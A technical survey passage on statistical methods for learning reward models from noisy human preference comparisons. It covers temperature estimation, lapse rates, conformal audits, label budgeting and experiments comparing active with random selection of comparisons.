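*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong temperature. It uses a rationality coefficient $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature, so a high $\beta$ means a consistent person. In simulated navigation tasks, when the simulated person was very erratic, a learner that always assumed $\beta=1$ did much worse than one that estimated $\beta$. Assuming too low a $\beta$ did much less harm than assuming too high a $\beta$.

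A learner that overestimates a labeller's rationality $\beta$ treats mistakes as strong evidence against the true reward function, and it also becomes confident too quickly. If the true gap is 3 and the labeller picks the worse response, the mistake adds 3.05 to the true function's log-loss when the learner assumes $\beta=1$, but 9.0 when it assumes $\beta=3$, which is almost the whole radius of the elementary set. More generally, the true function gives a mistake at gap $g$ a probability of at most $e^{-\beta g}$, a bound that falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

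Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when $\beta$ is uncertain. They support this with a proposition that, if the person never errs, the true reward function fits best for any $\beta$ the learner assumes. The proposition as stated is wrong for comparisons, because a reward function that ranks the options the same way with larger gaps between them fits better.

The recommendation also depends on the rewards having a fixed size. If the confidence set contains every weight vector shorter than $S$, a learner that assumes too high a $\beta$ can compensate by shrinking the weight vector, and so the rewards, without leaving the set. Assuming too low a $\beta$ is then the more dangerous error. For example, if $S$ limits the reward gap to 3 and the answers fit a gap of 3 at $\beta=1$, a learner that assumes $\beta=0.5$ needs a gap of 6, which the set excludes.

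In the paper's test with real people, seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for every one of five reward functions. Estimating $\beta$ helped with the demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control interface was slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The evidence that overestimating rationality hurts learning from comparisons therefore comes mainly from simulation.

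### Order, length and fatigue

People's answers also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the responses are shown. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the response shown second by 5.1 percentage points. For two equally good responses, this would be the same as adding about 0.10 to the second one's reward. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and on average people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Randomising the order prevents the effect from favouring any particular response, but makes the answers slightly noisier.

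Bakshi and colleagues found that people's votes were less one-sided when two models' answers differed a lot in length. Each standard deviation of difference in length multiplied the effective score gap by 0.92. This effect is separate from any general preference for long answers, which would shift the reward itself.

There is little direct evidence about fatigue. In the study of stories, people kept a steady pace throughout, which makes it less likely that they started rushing. But they may have read less carefully as they tired, so their error rate could still have risen. To measure any change, researchers would have to repeat early comparisons late in a session.

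### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model also requires preferences to be transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) studies one of the mildest versions of this condition: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time.

A group's answers can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 67% of the answers. With equal numbers of answers to each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. After enough answers, the fit's confidence intervals would be narrow, so a selection rule would treat the three responses as known ties and select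 other comparisons.

It is unclear how common such cycles are in people's judgements of language model responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human preferences as often intransitive, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built its own cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

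*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't show that the underlying preferences are cyclic, because random errors can also produce cycles. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compares each pair once will produce a cycle 12.7% of the time.

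Finding no violation isn't evidence of transitivity either, because the data may be too sparse to reveal one. Toyoda therefore reverses the usual test and assumes a violation until the answers rule it out. If the better response in each of three pairs wins exactly 60% of the recorded answers, the test needs about 105 answers per pair to establish transitivity at the 5% level. A dataset with one or two answers per comparison has far too few for this test.

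### Whether seeking near-ties raises the error rate

Selection rules such as Zhao and Jun's concentrate on comparisons where it is still uncertain which response is better, and many of these are near-ties. People will pick the worse response more often on near-ties, but the Bradley-Terry model already allows for this, predicting that the worse response wins 45% of the time at a reward gap of 0.2. The guarantees are at risk only if people's answers are noisier than the model predicts.

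The human evidence on this is inconclusive. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were less stable on comparisons that they considered difficult and that took them longer, but small reward gaps could explain this without any extra noise. On Arena, votes between unrelated models with very similar scores were, if anything, slightly more decisive than predicted. In the closest fifth of pairs, the observed log-odds rose 1.08 times as fast as results against other models implied. However, this analysis left out ties, which Arena voters can choose, whereas a labeller who has to pick a response may guess. Equal ratings don't always mean a tie, since annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

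Even without extra noise, near-ties are more vulnerable to small biases. An order effect of 0.10 can't reverse a gap of 1, but it reverses any gap below 0.10 if the better response always appears first. Coin flips do less harm because they don't change the gap's sign. If 10% of answers are coin flips, a small gap shrinks by a tenth, and determining its sign takes about 23% more answers.

A rule that selects the widest interval has a different problem, because it tends to pair responses with very different features. If Bakshi and colleagues' results carry over to single responses, people judge such pairs less decisively than similar ones. The answers collected would then be noisier than a random sample of comparisons had suggested.

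The choice of pairs can also change the result even when it doesn't affect the noise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, frequently sampled pairs have more influence on the fitted scores. In the example with 10% coin flips, A's true lead over C is 5.89. A learner that compares only neighbouring responses estimates it as 4.51, one that compares all three pairs equally often as 3.86, and one that compares only A and C as 2.89. All three learners question the same people, who make the same kinds of mistakes, and more data would not bring their estimates together. If the model of how people answer were correct, all three would converge on 5.89.

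Simulations by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, suggest that the source of the noise matters as well as its amount. When simulated people erred mostly on close comparisons, a Bayesian learner that chose its questions still needed fewer of them than one that asked at random. When the weights people gave to features varied from one question to the next, choosing questions helped only if the variation was small. A surprising answer may then reflect a passing change in what the person cares about, and the learner picks its next questions based on a preference that no longer exists.

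## Setting the width when the noise is unknown

A learner can allow for most of these departures from the assumed noise, but each remedy requires extra answers or replaces one assumption with a weaker one that someone still has to check.

### Measuring the temperature

Asking people the same question twice is an obvious way to find out how erratic they are. If someone's two answers are independent and agree a share $a$ of the time, on comparisons of similar difficulty, then their usual favourite wins with probability

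$$p=\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big).$$

The probability that a person picks the better response depends only on the reward gap divided by the temperature, so repeating a comparison can't separate the two. It can give the ratio of two people's temperatures if they share a reward function. For example, if one picks the better response 90% of the time and the other 75%, their log-odds are 2.2 and 1.1, so the second person's temperature is twice the first's. Even with 50 independent answers from each person, the standard error of the ratio would be about 37%, so in practice one has to pool many comparisons. People who remember their first answer also look more consistent than they are.

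To get the temperature itself, one needs a comparison whose reward gap is known. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, use money for this. Their system could, for example, learn what it costs households to shift their electricity use. Write $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature. The procedure has three steps:

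1. Fit the costs from ordinary comparisons. This gives $\beta\theta$, the true weights multiplied by an unknown factor.
2. Offer the same option twice with different payments. If the payments differ by $\Delta p$, the person picks the better-paid one with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta p)$.
3. Estimate $\beta$ from these choices by maximum likelihood, and divide the fitted weights by it.

With $K$ answers to each kind of question, the error in any cost difference is at most

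$$\frac{2\gamma_1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K-d(d+1)/2}}+\frac{4BL\gamma_2}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the error in the fitted weights. In the second, $\gamma_2$ bounds the error in $\beta$, and $BL$ bounds the size of the costs. The overall bound requires $\gamma_2\le\beta/2$, so it doesn't cover people who answer almost at random.

An answer is most informative about $\beta$ when the payment difference $\Delta p$ makes $\beta\,\Delta p$ about 2.4, so that the person takes the higher payment 92% of the time. A hundred such answers give a standard error of 15% of $\beta$. If the difference is so large that the person always takes the higher payment, the estimate of $\beta$ grows without limit.

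I expect that to happen almost every time with real people. Anyone offered the same task for \$5 or \$6 will take the \$6, even if they are quite erratic about whether to run the washing machine at night. Landolt and colleagues chose identical options to simplify the analysis, and point out that any pair would do in principle. It seems better to add various payments to one side of a difficult comparison and measure how quickly people's choices change with the amount.

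Language model responses don't usually have prices. Ghosal and colleagues get known reward gaps by telling people which reward function to pursue. They ask five questions for each of four reward functions, and even if all 20 questions had the most informative gap, the standard error would be 34%. They acknowledge that the method favours simplicity over practicality, because people have to adopt someone else's goals. The result may also not carry over to other tasks. When they simulated demonstrations by overly optimistic people, the best-fitting $\beta$ changed from one reward function to another, and estimating it didn't help.

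Ranking responses doesn't require knowing the temperature if everyone shares the same one. The temperature matters when comparing a reward gap with something outside the data, such as a price or a reward bound set in advance.

### Guessing the margin

Some algorithms require as input how close the closest comparison is to an even split. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) replaces this number with a series of guesses. Its labellers call a single action good or bad instead of comparing options. For every action, the probability of "good" differs from one half by more than the margin $\Delta$. If an expert is right at least 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is about 0.3.

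The procedure starts with a guess of $\Delta'=\tfrac12$:

1. Ask as many questions as the theory requires for a margin of $\Delta'$, and fit the probability of each answer.
2. Accept the fit if every predicted probability in the pool is more than $\Delta'/2$ away from one half.
3. Otherwise halve $\Delta'$ and start again.

The check works because step 1 makes the predictions accurate to within about $\Delta'/2$, whether or not the guess is right. A prediction that passes must then be on the correct side of one half. Once the guess falls below the true margin, every prediction passes. The $n$-th guess gets an error probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$, and these add up to $\delta$. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality in step 2 the wrong way round, but the text describes the intended check.)

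For a task with $H$ steps, the total number of questions is of order

$$\frac{H\dim(\mathcal F)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $\dim(\mathcal F)$ is the larger of the eluder dimension and a measure based on covering numbers. This is the same order as with a known margin. Each halving quadruples the number of questions, so the last round accounts for most of them. The last guess is at least half the true margin, which makes the total at most about 5.3 times what a known margin would require, before logarithms.

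The same idea could apply to comparisons, with the probability that the first response wins in place of the probability of "good". A reward gap of 1.39 then corresponds to a margin of 0.3, and a gap of 0.1 to a margin of 0.025, which needs 144 times as many questions. The procedure would never stop if the pool contained an exact tie, so a practical version needs a smallest guess, below which it treats the remaining comparisons as ties. Kong and Yang also give a version that tolerates a few near-ties. Its bound grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^4$ as the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the user has to know how common near-ties are.

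The check can't detect a bad choice of function class. If no function in the class matches how people answer, predictions can be far from one half and still on the wrong side of it.

### Standard errors that allow for a wrong model

The usual standard error trusts the answer model to say how much answers vary. Statisticians often replace it with one that measures the variation in the data. For labeller $j$, add up the prediction errors, each multiplied by the feature difference:

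$$u_j=\sum_{s\,\in\,j}(y_s-\hat p_s)\,z_s,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\theta)=H^{-1}\Big(\sum_j u_ju_j^\top\Big)H^{-1}.$$

If answers are independent and follow the model, the middle matrix is close to $H$, so the formula gives approximately the usual $H^{-1}$. If one person's answers all err in the same direction, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the interval gets wider.

In the running example, response C won 30 of 40 comparisons with the reference. If four people gave ten answers each and chose C 10, 9, 7 and 4 times, the errors summed for each person, at a win share of 75%, are 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −3.5. The squares of these sums add up to 21, compared with 7.5 expected under the model, so the standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The approximate interval for C's lead widens from [0.38, 1.81] to [−0.10, 2.30].

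Even this interval is too narrow, because four people are too few to estimate how much people vary. The usual small-sample correction widens it to [−1.15, 3.34]. The method needs a record of who gave which answer, and it needs dozens of labellers to work well. For a neural reward model, one can instead retrain the model several times on random resamples of the labellers and measure the spread of the results. This takes little compute if only the last layer is trained.

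These standard errors give a valid interval for the best-fitting reward, but not for the true one. In the earlier example with 10% coin flips, a robust 95% interval contains the best-fitting gap of 2.25 about 95% of the time, but with enough answers it almost never contains the true gap of 2.94. For a single comparison with independent answers, the robust interval is identical to the usual one. The best-fitting reward also depends on which comparisons the learner asks about, so a selection rule changes the quantity that the interval estimates.

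### Adding a lapse rate

Inattention can be corrected at the source by including it in the answer model. If a labeller answers at random on a share $\ell$ of comparisons, then

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{\ell}{2}+(1-\ell)\,\sigma(\text{gap}).$$

With $\ell=0.1$, a single answer adds at most $\log 20\approx3.0$ to a function's log-loss, whereas a mistake at a gap of 6 adds 6.0 under the plain Bradley-Terry model.

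The betting proof for the elementary confidence set works with any answer model, including this one. If $\ell$ is unknown, one can list every combination of a reward function and a lapse rate as a separate candidate. With 1,000 functions and ten possible lapse rates, the radius rises from 9.9 to 12.2. This small increase is acceptable if the true rate is one of the ten or very close to one.

However, answers to a single comparison can't determine the lapse rate, because a smaller reward gap would explain them just as well. The data must contain small and large gaps linked by the same reward function, or questions with obvious answers. Labellers get an obvious question wrong only when they lapse and guess incorrectly, so the error rate is $\ell/2$. If $\ell$ is 10%, a hundred such questions estimate it with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and reducing this to 2 points takes about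 475.

A lapse rate also changes which comparisons are worth asking about. With 10% lapses, an answer carries 81% as much information about the gap as it would without lapses when the two options are tied, but only 43% as much when the gap is 3. The log-likelihood may also have several peaks, which makes the fit harder to compute, and the ellipsoid theorems no longer apply directly.

The formula assumes that distracted people choose each response equally often. If they tend to pick the longer one, the fitted reward will favour length. People may also recognise obvious questions as tests and pay more attention to them.

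### A limited number of corrupted answers

Some answers may be wrong in no particular pattern, or wrong on purpose. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) models such corruption for numerical rewards by letting an adversary choose the feedback freely in at most $C$ rounds.

For comparisons and a finite list of candidates, such a limit leads to a simple confidence set. Changing one recorded answer shifts the difference in log-loss between two functions by the difference between the gaps they predict. If rewards lie between −3 and 3, this is at most 12, so a radius of

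$$\log\frac N\delta+12\,C$$

is enough, even if the adversary sees each honest answer before changing it. With 1,000 candidates and ten corrupted answers, the radius is 130 instead of 9.9. Excluding a candidate that reverses a gap of 3 then takes about 48 honest answers to that comparison instead of four.

This is useful only if the limit on corrupt answers is a fixed number. If a tenth of all answers may be corrupt, the radius grows by 1.2 per answer. A candidate that predicts a tie where the true gap is 1 loses only 0.11 per honest answer, so the set would never exclude it. A lapse rate is much better for ordinary carelessness, because random mistakes partly cancel and an adversary's don't.

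An algorithm can run without a chosen value of $C$, but its guarantee still depends on $C$. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) keeps several confidence sets, one for each guess $2^\ell$ of the value of $C$, where $\ell$ is now the number of the guess. Each set is the overlap of two ellipsoids. One uses all the data, and its radius must include a factor of $2^\ell$. The other uses only the data assigned to that guess, which is likely to contain little corruption if the guess is high. In every round, the algorithm picks one of the sets at random and uses it to choose an action.

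*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites two regret bounds for unknown $C$, here the total size of the corruption in numerical rewards. The more general bound is of order $d^{4.5}\sqrt T+d^4C$. It improves to $d\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ if contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features ($d=10$) the factor on $C$ is 10,000 in the first bound and about 32 in the second. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies corrupted comparisons. It cites a proof that, for linear contextual bandits with numerical rewards and known $C$, no method can avoid regret that grows in proportion to $C$.

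### Modelling each labeller

If labellers differ in how erratic they are, the learner can give each one a temperature and choose whom to ask. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) give labeller $j$ a separate coefficient $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each category $k$ of prompt, such as law or music. The algorithm picks the comparison and the labeller together, to maximise

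$$\det\!\big(H+\beta^2\,\sigma'(\beta\,\hat\theta^\top z)\,zz^\top\big).$$

They prove that the most consistent labeller isn't always the most informative. The reason is easiest to see from the factor $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta g)$, which measures how much an answer reveals about a gap of size $g$:

| Labeller | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic, $\beta=0.8$ | 0.154 | 0.049 |
| Consistent, $\beta=2$ | 0.786 | 0.010 |

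At a gap of 3, the consistent labeller almost always picks the better response, so its choices give little evidence of how much better that response is. The erratic labeller picks the worse response 8% of the time, and the frequency of these mistakes is evidence about the size of the gap.

Liu, Shi and Sun take this as a reason to ask non-lawyers about legal questions. The theorem doesn't really support that, because their model assumes everyone shares one reward function, so a non-lawyer adds random errors but no new perspective. For finding out which response is better, the more consistent labeller is always preferable. Using mistakes to measure a gap also requires knowing the labeller's temperature accurately. If the true $\beta$ is 20% below the assumed one, gaps estimated from that person's answers will be 20% too small.

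The theory treats all these coefficients as known, so they would have to be estimated from earlier data. With 50 labellers and ten categories, there are 500 of them. Collecting twenty answers for each would take 10,000 labels and still leave standard errors of at least 34%.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, reduce the number of unknowns by predicting $\beta$ from information about the labeller, such as age or education. Their program alternates between improving the reward and improving this prediction. They fix part of the formula for $\beta$ in advance, which sets the scale of the rewards. The resulting intervals are wider than if $\beta$ were known. They replace the information matrix for the reward weights, $I_{\theta\theta}$, with

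$$I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma\theta},$$

where $\gamma$ stands for the unknown part of the formula for $\beta$. The subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate it.

In simulations that followed the assumed model, nominal 95% intervals for the parameters covered the truth 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time after 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. But the intervals were wide, with an average length of 2.5 after 200 comparisons and 1.3 after 600, although none of the true parameters was larger than 0.5. An interval of average length would therefore usually include zero, even after 600 comparisons.

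The paper's interval for the reward gap between two responses wrongly adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. Both rewards use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated wherever the responses come from. The width should depend on the feature difference $z$, as it does in the ellipsoid. The paper also gives a more cautious formula for dependent responses, which is safe in every case.

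The guarantees in Liu, Lu and Sun also require independently drawn comparisons, which active selection doesn't provide. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey describes valid inference as a largely open problem when questions are chosen adaptively and the labellers are also mixed.

### A random audit

None of these models has to be exactly right if the predictions can be corrected using a separate sample of human answers. The sample should consist of pairs drawn at random from the prompts and responses that matter, and the reward model must not have been trained on it.

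The simplest correction is to refit a single factor that multiplies every predicted gap. With 200 audit answers and typical gaps of 1.4, the factor's standard error is about 13%. Refitting it fixes general overconfidence but can't correct a comparison that the model ranks the wrong way round.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the answer model. For a nominal level of 90%:

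1. For each of the $n$ audit pairs, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new comparison, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 100 audit pairs, $q$ is the 91st smallest score. If $q$ is 0.7, the program keeps any answer with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A prediction of 80% for one response then leaves only that response, while 65% leaves both. The set of remaining answers contains the next person's answer at least 90% of the time, averaged over audits and new comparisons, but it doesn't have to contain the better response. If the responses are truly tied, the set may correctly contain both answers, and we still don't know whether more labels would separate them.

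Researchers are only starting to use such methods in preference training. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses conformal prediction to weight each preference in the training loss, and notes that alignment pipelines rarely include such methods. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) combines conformal prediction with pessimism in direct preference optimization and gives finite-sample guarantees. It uses a fixed dataset and leaves online collection to future work.

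Answers to actively chosen comparisons can't replace the audit. Suppose a model predicts that the option it scores higher will win 80% of the time in every comparison. That option actually wins 90% of the time in three quarters of the pool and 50% in the remaining quarter, so the prediction is correct on average. A rule that selects for uncertainty draws three quarters of its questions from that last quarter of the pool. The higher-scored option then wins only 60% of the answers collected, and recalibrating on them would shrink the predicted gap from 1.39 to 0.41.

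Reweighting can correct this if the program's probability of picking each pair is known. Each answer from the easy part should count three times and each answer from the difficult part one third, which brings the average back to 80%. This reduces precision, so 300 weighted answers give about as precise an estimate as 129 random ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* cites a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues that extends conformal prediction to this kind of shift in the inputs. That method assumes that pairs are drawn independently, but an active learner's choices depend on earlier answers.

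Most selection rules always pick the pair with the highest score, so every other pair has no chance of being picked. Weighting can't make up for answers that were never collected. Picking a random pair 10% of the time solves this, since no weight then exceeds 10. A small separate audit is easier to analyse, but it has to be repeated after the language model changes, because the new responses may be unlike the ones that people judged.

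### Dividing 1,000 labels

With a budget of 1,000 labels, a reasonable plan is to spend 700 on chosen comparisons, 200 on a random audit and 100 on repeating half of the audit questions to the same people a few days later. The table gives 95% ranges for other amounts. It assumes that people pick the option the model scores higher 70% of the time, that they repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, and that answers are otherwise independent.

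| Labels spent | Audit: agreement with the model | Audit: actual coverage of 90% conformal sets | Repeats: how often people give their usual answer | Widening of the learner's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 84–95% | 71–87% | 5% |
| 200 | ±6.4 points | 86–94% | 74–85% | 12% |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | 87–93% | 76–84% | 29% |

Using 300 labels for checks widens the learner's intervals by about 20%, whereas allowing for differences between people widened C's interval by 67% in the example with four labellers, even before the small-sample correction.

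An audit of 200 would probably reveal the error in a model whose predicted agreement is 80% when its actual agreement is 70%, but not if the prediction were 75%. If, in the repeats, people give their usual answer 80% of the time, no reward model can match more than about 80% of single answers, so a model at 70% can improve by at most 10 points. With only 100 repeats, this limit is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

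The number of people matters as much as the number of answers. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, an audit of 200 answers has a margin of ±7.2 points with 50 people and ±15.4 points with four. Someone who has worked with the same labellers on similar prompts could skip the repeats and use those labels for the audit instead.

The audit answers can also help train the final reward model. The audit result then applies to the model before that last round of training, and checking the new model would require fresh answers.

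### Assumptions removed and assumptions left

| Remedy | Assumption it removes | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from known gaps | a known temperature | logistic answers, and equal consistency on test and real questions |
| Guessed margin | a known smallest margin | no exact ties, and a function class that contains the truth |
| Standard errors grouped by person | independent answers and correct noise | dozens of independent people; covers only the best-fitting reward |
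| Lapse rate | constant attention | lapses that favour neither response |
| Corruption-robust set | honest answers throughout | few corrupted answers, and a reward bound |
| Temperature for each labeller | equally erratic labellers | one shared reward function, and enough data on each labeller |
| Conformal prediction with a random audit | a correct answer model | future comparisons and people like those in the audit; covers answers, not rewards |
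| Reweighted active answers | randomly drawn comparisons | known selection probabilities, none of them zero |

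## Testing whether active selection pays

An audit measures how good a reward model is, but not whether actively selecting the comparisons improved it. To test that, a developer has to train a second model on randomly chosen comparisons and see which model does better. The table lists tests of this kind by five groups: Das and colleagues; Melikidze and colleagues; Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*; Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*; and Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

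| Experiment | Source of the labels | Candidate pool | Labels | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | sentiment classifier | 5,000 pairs | 250 active, 2,000 random | more accurate reward model |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | existing dataset | 8,000 pairs, with extra near-ties | up to 4,000 each | more accurate reward model |
| Shen, Sun and Ton | reward model | about 20,000 pairs per round | 125 to 1,000 per round | D-optimal rules did best |
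| Lin and colleagues | reward model trained on people's choices | 3,000 pairs per round | 50 per round | higher-scoring responses |
| Melikidze and colleagues | large language model | 30 responses per prompt | one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts | three rules worse, two much better |
| Oh and colleagues | reward models and GPT-5 models | responses from the model in training | equal for both | lower win rate in 17 of 27 settings |

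None of these groups had people label the comparisons it selected. Their results disagree partly because they tested different selection rules, and partly because some evaluated a reward model while others evaluated a language model trained on the labels.

### Film reviews and dialogue

Das and colleagues had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled each pair of completions by picking the more positive one. A reward model trained on 250 labels chosen by the widest-interval rule, 5% of the pool, ranked held-out pairs more accurately than one trained on 2,000 random labels. They then trained one language model against a reward model built from 500 chosen labels, and another against the best reward model built from random labels. The first language model won 60% of the comparisons.

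An eightfold saving is impressive, but this task is unusually favorable to active selection. Positive sentiment is simple to learn, and the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. People are less consistent, so some human labels are needed just to average out their errors.

The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The labels seem to be the choices already recorded there, while a separate reward model measured how difficult each pair was. In the source data, about 43% of the pairs had a reward gap between −1 and 1, and 19% had a gap above 3. Das and colleagues built a training pool in which these shares were 56% and 12.5%, to show the importance of careful selection. Active selection again gave a more accurate reward model, and the resulting policy won 60% of comparisons on 2,000 prompts. That figure has a sampling error of about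 one percentage point, which doesn't include variation between training runs. A developer whose pool has fewer pairs with small reward gaps might see a smaller advantage.

The algorithm in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem in six ways:

| Step | Proved version | Version in the experiments | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | weights each answer by its slope | leaves out the slopes | it survives |
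| Final reward estimate | average of all estimates | last estimate | it survives without the slopes |
| Timing | one comparison at a time | batches | it becomes much weaker |
| Fitting | exact best fit within the reward bound | gradient steps | it needs the fit to converge within the bound |
| Candidates | every pair of responses to a prompt | a fixed list of pairs | it covers only the listed pairs |
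| Final policy | picks the response with the highest reward | reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | it no longer applies |

Das and colleagues point out the first change and correctly say that it doesn't affect the theorem. The proof already replaces the slopes with their smallest possible value. Without the slopes, the width of every comparison can only shrink as answers arrive, so the last estimate is at least as safe as the average.

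Choosing comparisons in batches weakens the guarantee more, because a batch can consist of near-copies of one comparison. The proof can then use only one answer per batch, so the guarantee for 4,000 answers in 20 batches is about as strong as for 20 answers. Since the bound was already very loose, the experiments are better evidence for the selection rule than the theorem is.

### Rules that use a network's features

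Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules, including random selection, on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, used a rule to choose a batch of pairs, and retrained a small network on the enlarged dataset. A larger reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

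Two versions of D-optimal design did best at ranking 500 responses to the same prompt and at picking the best of them. Both apply the classical method to the last layer of the network, with the slopes included, but only one counts information from earlier batches as well as the current one. The other rules gave less stable results. Smaller batches worked better, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent retraining adds little to the work of human labelling.

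Lin and colleagues applied the widest-interval rule to a whole language model. Like Verma and colleagues, they use gradients as features, but they take the gradients of the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities. They compress the gradients of a low-rank adapter to 8,192 numbers and scale each compressed gradient to length 1. Without this scaling, the rule would favour short responses, because they tend to have larger gradients.

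In each round, Lin and colleagues chose 50 of 3,000 pairs, labelled them with a reward model trained on people's choices, and continued training the language model. On summarisation and long question answering, their rule gave higher average rewards than random selection for all three models. Their method also beat that of Das and colleagues, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because theirs generated new responses after each round, while the version of Das and colleagues' method that they ran kept the original ones. The reward model that graded the final responses had also labelled the training pairs, so the grades could not expose its errors. Lin and colleagues add that they expect different rules to perform similarly on very noisy data, and that the differences tend to shrink for larger models.

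In experiments with simulated robots, the benefit of active selection depended on how the learning method estimated uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik compared active and random selection of questions in five methods. Active selection did significantly better with an ensemble, the Laplace approximation and a sampling method, but not with dropout. Their own Kalman filter did about equally well with random questions, so active selection contributed little to its good predictions.

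The benefit of active selection also depends on the number of features. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated learner needed 958 random questions on average to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and a rule called boundary lookahead reduced it to 413. But in the test with the most features, information gain needed more questions than random selection. The averages also exclude the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, for which the number of questions could not be estimated reliably.

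### Seeking large differences in quality

Melikidze and colleagues tested three rules from research on dueling bandits and proposed two of their own. InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability has the widest interval. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, the leader-and-follower rule of Pásztor and colleagues, are designed to pick good responses. The two new rules are designed to pick a good response and a bad one.

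The simpler of the two, DeltaUCB, picks the pair

$$\arg\max_{j\neq k}\ \sigma\big(U(y_j)-L(y_k)\big),$$

where $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower bounds on a response's reward. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, this normally pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound. In the running example it picks B and A, using the approximate intervals.

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a reward for each response uniformly at random between its bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest draw. In the running example, if the reference response is also a candidate, the first pick is B about three quarters of the time. The second pick is the reference about two thirds of the time and A otherwise.

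Each rule chose one pair of responses per prompt, and the language model Qwen3-235B judged which response was better. Melikidze and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on each dataset by direct preference optimization and measured its average gain on four benchmarks. Separately, they trained a reward model on each dataset and measured its gain on RewardBench 2. They treat differences below 0.008 on the first measure and 0.02 on the second as noise.

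| Rule | Average quality gap in the chosen pairs (judge's scale of 1 to 5) | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (fixed large and small model) | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

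The three bandit rules produced worse training data for the language model than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB selected excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. InfoMax often chose small, older models because their quality was erratic, so even the winning responses were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling also produced a worse reward model than random selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues had adapted it to reward-model training in 2024, and Melikidze and colleagues took most of their network's settings from that work.

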